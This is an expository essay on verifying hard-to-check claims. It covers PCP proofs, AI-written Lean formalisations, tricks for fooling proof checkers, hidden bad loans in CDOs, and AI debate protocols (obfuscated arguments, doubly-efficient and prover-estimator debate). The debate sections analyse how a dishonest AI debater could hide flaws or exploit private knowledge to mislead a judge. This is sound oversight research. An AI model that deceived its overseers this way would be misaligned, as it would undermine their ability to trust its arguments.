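A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. To check a line, a computer looks up the earlier lines it cites and tests whether the rule permits the step, which doesn't require finding the proof or understanding it. If the lines are short and the rules simple, each line takes a bounded amount of work to check, so the total time is proportional to the proof's length.

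A judge may be unable to check every line of a very long proof. Spot checks of an ordinary proof don't help, because if one line in 13 million is wrong, a judge who samples a thousand lines will catch it only about once in 13,000 attempts. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which complexity theorists proved in the early 1990s, shows how to rewrite any formal proof so that the judge needs to read only a fixed number of bits, at random places. A correct proof always passes this check, while any purported proof of a false claim fails at least half the time. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million.

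A simple version shows how one error can spread through a whole proof. We can write the checker's work as equations modulo 2 in $m$ unknown bits, and we assume for now that the equations are linear. The prover writes a table containing the sum modulo 2 of every subset of the bits. The judge flips a coin for each equation and adds the equations whose coins come up heads. If any equation is false, the total is false exactly half the time, because including that equation switches the total between true and false. The total involves some subset of the bits, so the judge can test it by reading a single entry in the table.

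The liar might fill the table with entries that don't come from any fixed set of bits. To catch this, the judge picks two random subsets and adds their entries. The result should match the entry for the bits that are in exactly one of the two subsets. If making the table consistent would require changing at least 10 per cent of its entries, the table fails this test at least 10 per cent of the time. If only a few entries are wrong, the judge can avoid them by reading each sum indirectly, as the total of two randomly placed entries. Real proofs also need products such as $a = bc$, which require a second table over pairs of bits.

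This version is impractical for the prover, because the first table alone has $2^m$ entries, which for 300 bits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The full theorem uses much shorter codes, and the best versions turn a proof of $L$ steps into one of about $L$ times a power of $\log L$. The prover still has to find the ordinary proof first, so the theorem makes checking much easier but proving slightly harder. The prover must also fix the whole table before learning which entries the judge will read, because otherwise he could invent suitable answers as he went along.

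Cryptography can also shorten what the judge reads. In a succinct non-interactive argument, or SNARG, a prover who holds a witness sends one message much smaller than the witness. Convincing messages for false claims may exist, but under hardness assumptions no efficient prover can find one. These assumptions therefore help honest debaters as well as liars, but only honest debaters who already have a witness or a proof, and the debater with the random graph has neither.

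In practice, a computer can often check everything. In September 2026, a commenter on the blog Computational Complexity wrote that Lean had made the PCP theorem obsolete for checking proofs.

### Proofs have become cheaper

Until recently, the obvious objection was that formal proofs took too much work for almost anyone to write. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that this took 11 days, 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

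A prize offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof in 1993, several mathematicians checked it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a gap, which took about a year to repair. If the prize had required entries to be Lean files, a computer could have rejected all 621 without anyone having to find the mistakes.

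The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that Claude's run would have cost $300,000 at list prices. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician in the title, had a five-year grant of £1 million for his own formalisation. He found that Claude's code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, but has only a little over five times as many lines. Checking time isn't strictly proportional to the number of lines, since one line of Lean can require a lot of computation.

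The agents were translating a proof that mathematicians already had. Buzzard puts the odds that Wiles's proof is right at 99.9 per cent and thinks the formal version adds nothing to the mathematics. Writing out this known argument in full took 11 days, but finding one may take far longer. However, Anthropic says that Claude has formalised many of its recent new results while proving them.

A software verification project is closer to the claims of absence in the planted models. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). They cover 239 entry points,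 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and each shows that no input under 64 megabytes will crash the program in a modelled computing environment.

There are about $2^{537{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, too many to test one by one. Yet according to the figures in OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed only about 600,000 lines of proof, or some 33 per instruction. A claim that something is absent can have a manageable proof even when the search space is enormous.

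The difference is probably that a well-written program avoids crashing for a reason, such as checking a length before copying data, and a proof can follow that reasoning. A random graph lacks a clique of 200 only by chance. Claude could also change a program that was hard to prove crash-free, and it prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs along the way. A debater who must answer a question about a given graph can't change the graph.

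### Ways to cheat a proof checker

A judge who demands proofs has to trust the proof checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives a bogus proof, a few lines long, that appeared as correct in Lean. It uses a function that extracts part of a text. According to its logical definition, the function returns nothing when given an extremely distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The two results contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's theorem.

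This wasn't a fault in Lean's core checker. A command that lists a proof's assumptions showed an extra one, and the Lean team fixed the bug within five days. Careful judges can defend against such tricks. Anthropic ran two independent checkers on its own proof, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Buzzard had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 flagged lines and saw no sign of cheating.

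It is harder to be sure that a proof establishes what the judge cares about. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof holds only for its own model and specification. The specification for Fermat's theorem is one line, and a program compared it with the statement in Mathlib. Software specifications are longer and easier to get wrong, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes finding a memory error in the Lean runtime that a verified compression program relied on. A liar who can't prove a false claim may therefore try to prove a true one that the judge will mistake for it.

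### What the rule rejects

A judge who accepts only proofs will reject some true claims, even with a perfect checker and an exact specification. Between 1995 and August 2026, a judge who required a formal proof would have rejected Fermat's Last Theorem, although Buzzard says most number theorists were completely sure of it.

The effect is starker in the seed example, where half the strings come from the generator and no efficient judge does much better than guessing. A judge who rejects every unproved claim is also right about half the time. Such a judge accepts no false claims but rejects essentially all true ones, so the rule only changes which mistakes the judge makes.

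Rejecting claims that lack a proof can be reasonable when the only harm is delay, as when someone refuses to install a program until a proof arrives. It is a bad policy when doing nothing is also dangerous. If a debater correctly warns that a plan will fail but can't prove it, a judge who ignores the warning may let the plan go ahead.

Rejecting a claim can't mean accepting its opposite. If one debater says a graph has no clique of 200 vertices and the other says it has one, both may be unable to prove their claims. The judge then has to leave the question open, and a training process that requires a winner has no basis for choosing one.

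An honest debater can sometimes retreat to a weaker claim. She can't prove that her graph has no clique of 200, but the spectral method lets her prove that it has none of 2,100, which might be enough for the judge's purpose. Alternatively, the judge can generate the graph at random. The judge then has the same reason as the honest debater to believe that it contains no large clique, and neither needs a proof. This works only for questions that the judge can generate at random, and most questions worth debating are about things that already exist.

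## A model from finance: bad loans hidden in derivatives

The planted puzzles so far are artificial, and few people have any reason to argue about them, but a seller could write one into a financial contract. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2009), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, describe a contract that contains a 1,000-digit number. The contract pays out only if one of the number's factors ends in the same digit as next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number. A seller who built the number by multiplying factors together can estimate what the contract is worth, but Goldman Sachs couldn't, because it couldn't factor the number.

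Nobody would buy such a contract, but Arora and his co-authors argue that sellers could hide the same kind of secret in products that banks actually sell. The false claim in their model is "we packaged these assets at random".

### Lemons and tranches

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how hidden information can stop a market from working. Suppose a good used car is worth $1,000, a fifth of used cars are worthless "lemons", and only sellers know which are which. Buyers will pay at most $800. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain, and nobody buys those. Trade can resume if owners value a good car at $200 less than buyers do, perhaps because they need the cash, and this $200 difference is called the lemon cost.

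A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, can reduce this cost. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011), in a shorter article with the same title, give the example of a bank with 100 mortgages. Each pays $1 million or, with probability 10 per cent, nothing. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million, called the senior tranche, and keeps the rest. If defaults are independent, the buyer has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing money. If the true default rate is 15 per cent, the whole pool is worth $5 million less, but the senior tranche's expected value falls by only about $150,000. The buyer therefore has much less reason to worry about what the bank knows. DeMarzo proved in 2005 that, for a single large pool, selling a senior tranche almost eliminates the lemon cost.

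### Rigging the pools

A large bank sells many CDOs, so it can choose which assets go into each one. In the model, the seller has $N$ classes of assets. A class might be loans in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. The seller creates $M$ derivatives, each based on $D$ assets from different classes. Assets in good classes default half the time, and assets in lemon classes always default. Buyers know that between 0 and $2n$ of the classes are lemons, but only the seller knows which ones. Everyone can see which assets are in each derivative.

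The simplest product is a "binary CDO", which pays a fixed sum unless more than $(D+b)/2$ of its $D$ assets default. If $D = 10{,}000$ and $b = 300$, the limit is 5,150 defaults. With no lemons, about 5,000 assets default, with a standard deviation of 50. The limit is three standard deviations above that, so the derivative fails about 0.13 per cent of the time. If the seller puts 600 lemons into it, the average rises to 5,300 and it fails about 99.9 per cent of the time, even though 94 per cent of its assets are good. If he spreads the same 600 lemons over 100 derivatives, each one's chance of failing rises only to 0.16 per cent. Arora and colleagues compare the concentrated lemons to a bloc of about $\sqrt{D}$ voters, which can swing an election if everyone else votes at random.

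So the seller chooses $m$ derivatives and puts about $d$ lemons into each, where $d$ is a small multiple of $\sqrt{D}$. We can draw the market as a graph, with asset classes on one side, derivatives on the other, and an edge wherever a derivative contains an asset from a class. The lemon classes and the rigged derivatives then form a dense subgraph, with far more edges between them than chance would produce. This is similar to a planted clique, except that some of the possible edges can be missing. The witness is a list of those classes and derivatives, and anyone who has it can check it by counting the edges.

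Rigging some of the derivatives takes the seller little more work than packaging them all honestly. A buyer who doesn't know which asset classes are lemons can try several tests. The seller gives every derivative the same number of edges, so counting edges doesn't help. Comparing pairs of derivatives works better, since two rigged ones tend to share lemon classes. Counting small loops in the graph combines the evidence from many pairs. To escape these tests, the seller has to keep $(md^2/n)^2$ well below $MD^2/N$, which limits how many derivatives he can rig.

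The planted dense subgraph assumption is that, within this limit and some others on the sizes, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a rigged market from a random one noticeably better than guessing. In their 2012 revision, Arora and colleagues say they chose almost the strongest form of the assumption consistent with known algorithms. They prove, without any assumption, that a random market almost certainly contains no dense subgraph of this kind. A buyer with unlimited computing power could therefore rule out rigging by checking every possible set of lemons.

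Planting is easy to get wrong. *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, a blog post from when the paper appeared, invited readers to tell rigged markets from honest ones and supplied a program to generate both. There are 1,000 classes and 1,000 derivatives, 25 of which are rigged, and each derivative should have 500 edges. But the program picks a rigged derivative's 15 lemons separately from its other assets, and about seven of them usually duplicate existing edges. A reader could therefore find all 25 rigged derivatives by counting edges, since they have about 493 each and every honest one has exactly 500.

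### What the buyers lose

Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost of a set of derivatives as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\text{payoff with no lemons}] - \min \mathbb{E}[\text{payoff with } 2n \text{ lemon classes}],$$

where the minimum is over all the ways the seller could place the lemons. A good class is worth half a unit on average, so without derivatives the cost is $n$. The table gives the other costs, leaving out constants and logarithms. A "CDO²" is a CDO whose assets are themselves CDOs.

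| Product | Random packaging | Rigged packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Binary CDO | $n \cdot N/(M\sqrt{D})$ | $n\sqrt{N/M}$ |
| Ordinary CDO, senior tranche | $n \cdot N/(MD)$ | $n\sqrt{N/(MD)}$ |
| Binary CDO² | close to 0 | $N/4$ |
| Ordinary CDO², senior tranche | close to 0 | $n\sqrt{N/(MD)}$ |

Suppose there are 16 times as many classes as derivatives and $D$ is 10,000. For binary CDOs, the formulas give costs of $0.16n$ with random packaging and $4n$ with rigging, so rigged derivatives make the lemon problem worse than having no derivatives. For ordinary CDOs, the costs are $0.0016n$ and $0.04n$, so rigging multiplies the cost by 25, but buyers still lose much less than they would without derivatives. The more alarming result therefore depends on the binary design. Arora and colleagues defend that design as a model of debt insurance, where even a small loss can bring a downgrade or a lawsuit.

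The binary CDO² is the worst case because its designer can set the outer threshold halfway between the number of inner CDOs that fail when the packaging is random and the number that fail when it is rigged. The product then almost always pays if the packaging was random and almost never if it was rigged.

### A worked example

Buyers who know about rigging will protect themselves by paying less, which hurts honest sellers. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a seller who needs cash and values a dollar's worth of assets at 90 cents. Good classes are now worth a dollar each, and a tenth of his $N$ classes are lemons, so his assets are worth $0.9N$. Buyers know only that the assets are worth between $0.8N$ and $N$.

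The seller can show confidence by keeping part of the product. If it is worth $f$ but buyers think it could be worth as little as $f_0$, he sells a share $(f/f_0)^{-10}$ of it, according to DeMarzo's analysis. He gains 10 cents on every dollar's worth he sells, so he would gain $0.09N$ if there were no hidden information. The last column shows how much of that gain he loses, as a percentage of $N$.

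| What he sells | $f_0$ | $f$ | Share sold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | $0.80N$ | $0.90N$ | 31% | 6.2% |
| The senior tranche of one CDO | $0.80N$ | $0.80N$ | 100% | 1.0% |
| Many binary CDOs, if buyers can rule out rigging | $0.75N$ | $0.76N$ | 88% | 2.3% |
| Many binary CDOs, if buyers can't | $0.60N$ | $0.80N$ | 6% | 8.5% |

In the last case the seller would have done better selling the assets directly. The values in the bottom two rows are assumed, not calculated for a particular market, and they put the seller at the top of the range that buyers consider possible. With $f = 0.7N$ in the last row, the loss would be 7.5 per cent, which is still worse than selling directly.

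### Evidence after the losses

A buyer has more information once the loans have defaulted. In the basic model, every asset in a lemon class defaults. In a good class of 30 assets, the chance that all of them default is about one in a billion, so the buyer can identify the lemons and see which derivatives the seller put them in. Rigged derivatives also stand out if honest ones almost never fail.

To avoid exposure, the seller needs lemons that resemble unlucky good assets. Arora and colleagues suggest default rates spread evenly between 20 and 80 per cent for good classes and between 50 and 80 per cent for lemons. Half of the good classes then look just like lemons. But nobody has proved from the main assumption that rigging stays hidden in this case. The 2012 paper proves a weaker result for a different way of planting the subgraph. If locating the subgraph is hard before the defaults, it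 remains hard afterwards, although buyers may be able to detect that one is there.

Arora, Barak and colleagues go further in their slides for a 2010 talk, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, and suggest that a cheated buyer has no apparent way to prove the cheating in court. This seems too strong. A commenter on Lipton's 2009 post *Helping Wall Street Cheat With Theory* asked whether all of one bank's customers could pool their results and show that they had received less than they should have. That wouldn't identify the rigged derivatives, but it could be good evidence against the bank.

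### Would this work in a real market?

The assumption might be false. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published with the 2011 article, notes that it is less standard than P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP would not be enough, because the result needs average-case hardness, as Barak notes in the comments on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*. That post, a blog summary of the paper, implies that P ≠ NP would be enough by calling the buyer's problem NP-complete.

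In the same comments, Keith Irwin objects that buyers might only need an approximate price. But a price accurate enough to reveal a large loss could also be used to distinguish rigged markets from honest ones, which the assumption rules out. His other objection, that the paper never estimates how long the search would take for real CDOs, is harder to answer. Barak agrees that he and his coauthors didn't study real derivatives, but expects real-world complications to make the problem harder. Replying to Lipton, Arora concedes that there are probably ways around the difficulty at moderate sizes.

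The paper's own numbers support Irwin. For CDO²s it sets $D = N^{0.3}$ and $d = 6\sqrt{D}$. With fewer than about 150,000 asset classes, these settings would require more lemons in each rigged derivative than the derivative has assets. The binary design has a similar problem with pools of 100 loans. If the limit is again three standard deviations above the average, the seller needs about 30 lemons in a pool to make it fail half the time, and a buyer who sampled a few loans might well notice.

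Real buyers also failed for simpler reasons. Rating agencies relied on simple simulations that would miss a dense subgraph even where a good algorithm could find it, and the market was too opaque for anyone to draw the graph. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had let an investor who was betting against a product called Abacus help choose its mortgages. Two banks that bought its tranches lost almost $1 billion within months. According to the allegation, they didn't know how Goldman had chosen the assets, so deceiving them didn't require a computational puzzle. The market's opacity also makes the theory difficult to test on historical data, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge.

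Braverman and Pasricha show in *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* that options on other options can be intractable to price even when nobody has private information or wants to cheat.

### Packaging that buyers can trust

An honest seller has no known short way to prove that his market contains no dense subgraph, so requiring a proof would exclude him too. Buyers can instead demand a packaging method that prevents rigging. Lipton suggests a protocol in which buyer and seller choose the random bits together. Arora and colleagues mention coin flips from a trusted public authority, but point out that real sellers package assets under many constraints and can't always follow a random draw.

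Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, considers a seller who derives the packaging by scrambling the current time with a cryptographic function. The seller can still try many different times, or rename the assets, until he gets a packaging he likes.

Zuckerman's solution is to make every seller use the same published graph, which buyers can check by comparison. The seller still decides which asset goes where, but the graph is an expander, in which any small set of assets is spread over many different derivatives. If each asset is in 100 derivatives, and any small set reaches at least 95 different derivatives per asset, few derivatives can contain more than one lemon. The seller can then change the total value of the senior tranches, through the placement of the lemons, by at most a tenth of the largest loss the lemons could cause.

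This guarantee is certain and doesn't depend on any hardness assumption. But it covers only markets where lemons are scarce compared with derivatives, and it doesn't extend to CDO²s. Zuckerman's explicit graphs also work only in enormous markets. With a million assets and a million derivatives, the formulas in his main theorem give a useful guarantee only against a single lemon. A graph drawn once at random with public coins would probably be more practical. It wouldn't come with a proof that it has no dense subgraph, but it almost certainly would have none, so it wouldn't matter much where the seller put the lemons.

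Another approach, considered in the 2009 paper, is to change the payoff so that the derivative pays if an odd number of its assets survive. When each good asset defaults half the time, a single good asset makes the chance of a payout exactly one half, however many lemons the derivative contains. But one more repaid loan could cancel the payout, and a seller who controlled the last loan to be settled could decide the result.

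The paper's more plausible design groups the assets in threes, takes the majority result in each group, then groups those results in threes and repeats. With 6,561 assets, 81 lemons raise the chance of a simple majority defaulting from 50 per cent to about 84 per cent. In the tree of majorities, they raise the chance of failure to at most 66 per cent. To rig this design, the seller must include so many lemons that buyers can detect them after the losses. But the design fails half the time even without lemons, so it wouldn't suit the cautious investors who buy senior tranches. The slides describe it as "very preliminary", and the 2012 version leaves the details to a future paper.

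The model depends on the contracts being exact. They list every asset and set a precise threshold, so the seller can calculate how many lemons will push a derivative over it. "Packaged at random" also has a definite mathematical meaning, so one can ask how much computation a buyer needs to refute that claim. A salesman is more likely to say that the loans are sound and well diversified. That claim can be just as false, but the seller can't calculate how well he has hidden the flaw, and buyers can look for it by asking to see the borrowers' payslips instead of searching a graph.

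## The factoring argument in AI debate and the protocols that answer it

A debater can sometimes build a lie without secret knowledge like that of the seller in the finance model, who knows which assets are bad. Nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number, but a fast test shows that it isn't prime. A debater who argues that it is prime knows that he is wrong, but he knows no better than his opponent where his argument fails. Barnes and Christiano used this number in 2020 to illustrate what they call an obfuscated argument.

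### A flaw that neither side can find

The honest debater in their example runs a primality test. A simple one uses a theorem of Fermat's: if $N$ is an odd prime, dividing $2^{N-1}$ by $N$ leaves a remainder of 1. For 10,403, the product from the toy case, the remainder is 9,296. So 10,403 isn't prime, although nothing in the calculation points to 101 or 103. Repeated squaring makes the calculation quick even for a 2048-bit number. (A few composite numbers pass this test, so in practice people use a stronger version, the Miller-Rabin test.)

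The dishonest debater chooses a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. If both claims were true, the number would be prime. The opponent has to say which claim is false, and the dishonest debater then splits that range in the same way. (It is simplest to stop the range at the square root of RSA-2048. One of the two primes is below the square root and the other is above it, so a longer range would contain both.)

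An opponent who could always choose the false claim could factor the number. Its square root has about 1,024 binary digits and each correct choice halves the range, so about 1,024 correct choices leave only the factor. Even if she chose correctly only 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, she would find the factor about once in 30,000 attempts, and she could check each result with one division. If factoring is hard, nearly every attempt to trace the flaw must therefore include at least one wrong choice.

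The honest debater can therefore say only that one of the two claims must be false. Her opponent can say the same about her argument, which also has two parts, a lemma and a proof that the lemma makes the primality test reliable. As the debate continues, one side defends each step and the other replies that the step is probably right but there is a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one, so the judge has to check a great many steps to notice a difference.

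Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could persuade the judge that checking a proof about primality is much easier than factoring. If a capable opponent can't find a mistake in the proof, that is evidence that there isn't one, whereas nobody would expect a debater to find the factor. The judge could also learn to distrust arguments that split a range into intervals. Barnes and Christiano worry more about cases where the honest and dishonest arguments don't differ so obviously, which they encountered in human debates about physics problems.

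An obfuscated argument is long, a few bad steps are enough to ruin it, and neither debater knows where they are. This is a problem because some honest arguments are also long and would fail if a few steps were wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would find any flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. Under this restriction, debaters who run in polynomial time can establish only claims in MA, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a randomised judge can check in polynomial time. The 2018 theorem, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, covered every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory.

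### Writing the whole argument out

One answer is to avoid the splitting. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) have the first debater write out every step of a computation, predicting what a human would say wherever the computation calls for human judgement. The second debater points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

If the computation takes $T$ steps, the honest side needs at most about $T \log T$ steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as $T$ grows. If the argument starts from a witness, such as a proposed plan and its justification, the honest debaters must also have that witness.

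This works because finding a bad line is never much harder than redoing the calculation. The honest debater can write out a primality test on RSA-2048 in a few thousand multiplications. The dishonest debater would need a line for each of the roughly $10^{308}$ possible factors up to the square root. He can't hide the false line in a summary such as "no factors in this interval", because the rules require him to show the steps.

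The drawback is that somebody has to write out the full argument in steps that a human could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a debater who submits a large program must document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The version a human could follow may be much longer than the AI system's own reasoning.

Expanding only the disputed part of an argument shortens a debate if the opponent knows which part to dispute. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that make sense to the AI system, and each expands into 1,000 steps that make sense to a human. The full version has a million lines. If the opponent picks one of the first 1,000 steps and the debater expands only that one, they need just 2,000 lines between them. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the factoring example to show that the opponent may not know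 which step to pick. She would then have to try all 1,000, which would again take about a million lines.

Human judgements also vary from person to person, so the 2023 paper has the first debater state the probability that a human would say yes. If the second debater disputes the figure, the judge collects real human answers and compares them with it. The number of answers needed is still constant if a small error in these probabilities changes the probability of the final result by at most $K$ times that error, for some fixed $K$. But with $K = 1$, the protocol as written needs about 20 million human answers to settle one dispute. That number is presumably much higher than necessary, and a version of the proof in Lean uses different constants.

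### Planted test questions

A debater who declares a hundred intervals free of factors is implicitly claiming that he can tell whether an interval contains one. The same post on debate and oracles suggests testing that claim. The opponent multiplies two new primes and asks a copy of the debater, with no memory of the debate, whether a particular interval contains a factor of the product. She knows the answer because she chose the primes. If the copy gets it wrong, she can move the debate to this new question and win by revealing the primes.

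This time the honest debater benefits from a puzzle that is easy to make and hard to solve. The test works only if she can make questions of the relevant kind along with their answers, and if the copy can't tell these questions from ones that come up in real debates.

The first condition can fail. A cryptographic hash function $H$ scrambles its input into a string of fixed length, and nobody knows a better way to reach a chosen output than trying inputs one after another. One problem built on $H$ is to find, for a given string $x$, a string $w$ such that $H(x, w)$ is all zeros. Bitcoin miners solve an easier version of this problem. Checking an answer takes one run of $H$, but the opponent can't make a solved example with little computation, because finding any pair that gives zeros is as hard as solving a given instance.

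Solved examples become easy to make again if the problem instead specifies both $x$ and a target $y$, and asks for a $w$ such that $H(x, w) = y$. The opponent can then choose $x$ and $w$ at random and calculate $y$. The post suggests that a maker needs this kind of freedom to adjust the puzzle to fit the solution. Someone who plants a clique has it too, because she can add whatever edges the clique requires. The test needs a solved-instance sampler for the questions in the debate, and some hard questions don't seem to have one.

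A reader raised a different objection in the comments, that the copy could answer "I don't know". The copy would see that it didn't know the factors of the new number, while the original debater might know the factors of his own. The author replied that repeated answers of "I don't know" would count as evidence only if the test questions were known to be about as hard as the disputed one, and that nobody knew how to state that assumption in a useful form. The author also mentioned another protocol with better properties, presumably the one below.

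### Making the opponent estimate

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. If neither of them can locate the flaw, she can't show that.

In the July 2026 version, a debate with $d$ levels of splitting goes as follows:

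1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. The judge draws a random yes or no using Bob's probability. Alice earns a small reward if the draw agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims, whose answers settle the claim by an agreed rule.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. The judge draws one combination and applies the rule, which gives 1 for true and 0 for false. If this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
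4. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's combinations imply a probability for it, which becomes the new figure in dispute, and they return to step 2.
5. At the bottom, a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The stakes grow by a fixed factor $\rho$ each round, so the human verdict, which comes last, counts most.

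Suppose Alice claims that a product of two large primes is prime, and splits the range of possible factors into four intervals. Bob has run the primality test, so he gives her claim a probability of 0, and the first draw goes against her. She says that 0 is too low. Bob now gives a probability of 1/4 to each of the four combinations in which exactly one interval contains the factor. Every draw from these makes her claim false, which agrees with Bob's probability of 0, so again she gains nothing.

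Alice picks one interval, which Bob says is empty with probability 3/4. When she splits it into four, he divides the remaining quarter evenly, so each smaller interval is empty with probability 15/16. Suppose a human can check an interval of this size. If Alice says that 15/16 is too low, she will gain 1/16 the 15 times in 16 that she is right and lose 15/16 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. If the stakes grow by a factor of 4, an honest prover would have gained 1/64 from the first draw.

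Alice gains very little from hiding one flaw among $q$ subclaims, because Bob is off by only about $1/q$ on the subclaim she picks, and by about $1/q^2$ if she hides the flaw again. To gain much, she would have to know better than Bob where the flaw is.

Planted puzzles give Alice that knowledge. If she multiplied the primes herself, she can pick the intervals that contain the factor and say that 15/16 is too high. She then gains 15/16, even though the human verdict shows that her original claim was false. The proof rules this out by letting Bob call on Alice's strategy. Irving explained in a reply to a commenter on the 2025 announcement that Bob needs to know what Alice knows, for example because he is a similar model and can see her thoughts or her context. If he can't, or if she is a much stronger model, the guarantee no longer applies. A trainer who uses this protocol therefore has to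 stop debaters from keeping private notes.

### Stability

Bob can use the same trick dishonestly. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on 100 subclaims, all of which are true. Bob gives her claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one of the subclaims is false, without saying which. By his account, each subclaim is 99 per cent likely to be true. Alice knows that they are all true, but when a human confirms the one she picks, she gains only 0.01. With $\rho = 4$ and a single split, she would have gained 1/16, or 0.0625, from an honest Bob, so he does better by lying.

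He can't do this with every kind of claim. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. As in the earlier example of the 99 papers, about a quarter of the supporting studies must be wrong to overturn the majority. If Bob says that her claim is certainly false, he has to give at least one supporting study a 1/4 or higher probability of being wrong. Alice picks that study and gains at least 0.25 when a human confirms the study, four times what she would have earned from an honest Bob.

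Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the difference stability. Take the true answers to the subclaims, and suppose that each one may be wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, with any dependence between the errors. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon$,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

The majority in the drug example is stable with $\rho = 4$. On average, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the supporting studies are wrong, so the chance that at least a quarter of them are wrong is at most $4\epsilon$. For a claim that needs all of its $q$ subclaims to be true, $\rho$ is $q$, because a single error in a random place is enough to change the conclusion.

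An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. That definition was based on how far each subclaim's probability could change *given* the answers to other subclaims, whereas the corrected one uses each subclaim's overall probability. The two can be very different. If exactly one of 100 subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, then each has a 99 per cent overall probability of being true. But given that the first 99 are true, the last is certainly false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the corrected version, found and fixed the error.

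### What the theorem guarantees

The corrected theorem has two parts. Completeness is the guarantee for honest provers. Suppose that, on all but a share $\gamma$ of questions, Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her argument, and that on all but a share $\gamma$ the argument is $\rho$-stable. Then she has a strategy that earns an expected payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

on all but a share $2\gamma$ of questions, however much computing power Bob has. He may gain from lies in the early rounds, but he eventually has to contradict himself or the human judge, and by then the stakes are higher.

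Soundness is the guarantee against dishonest ones. For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computing power. This part doesn't require stability, so Alice can't escape it by choosing a fragile argument or subclaims that nobody can answer.

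Together, the two parts mean that if Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then adapts to it, she does best by answering correctly on nearly all questions. The guarantee covers the average over a set of questions, not each question. A trainer can also use Alice's average payoff as a test. If it stays well below $1/\rho^{d+1}$, either training hasn't worked or the questions don't have stable arguments that she can make.

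Bob's reply is a circuit of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right),$$

where $n$ is the length of the question and each gate can call on Alice's strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as comparable to Alice's own effort, which is fair in theory if $q$ is a small constant. The factor $q\,2^{3q}$ is 128 for two subclaims but about 10 billion for ten. For a vote among 99 papers it is more than $10^{91}$, so Alice would have to split the vote into small groups. The margin also has to be much smaller than the honest payoff. With $\rho = 4$, five levels and a margin of 1 per cent of that payoff, $1/\eta^2$ is about 170 billion.

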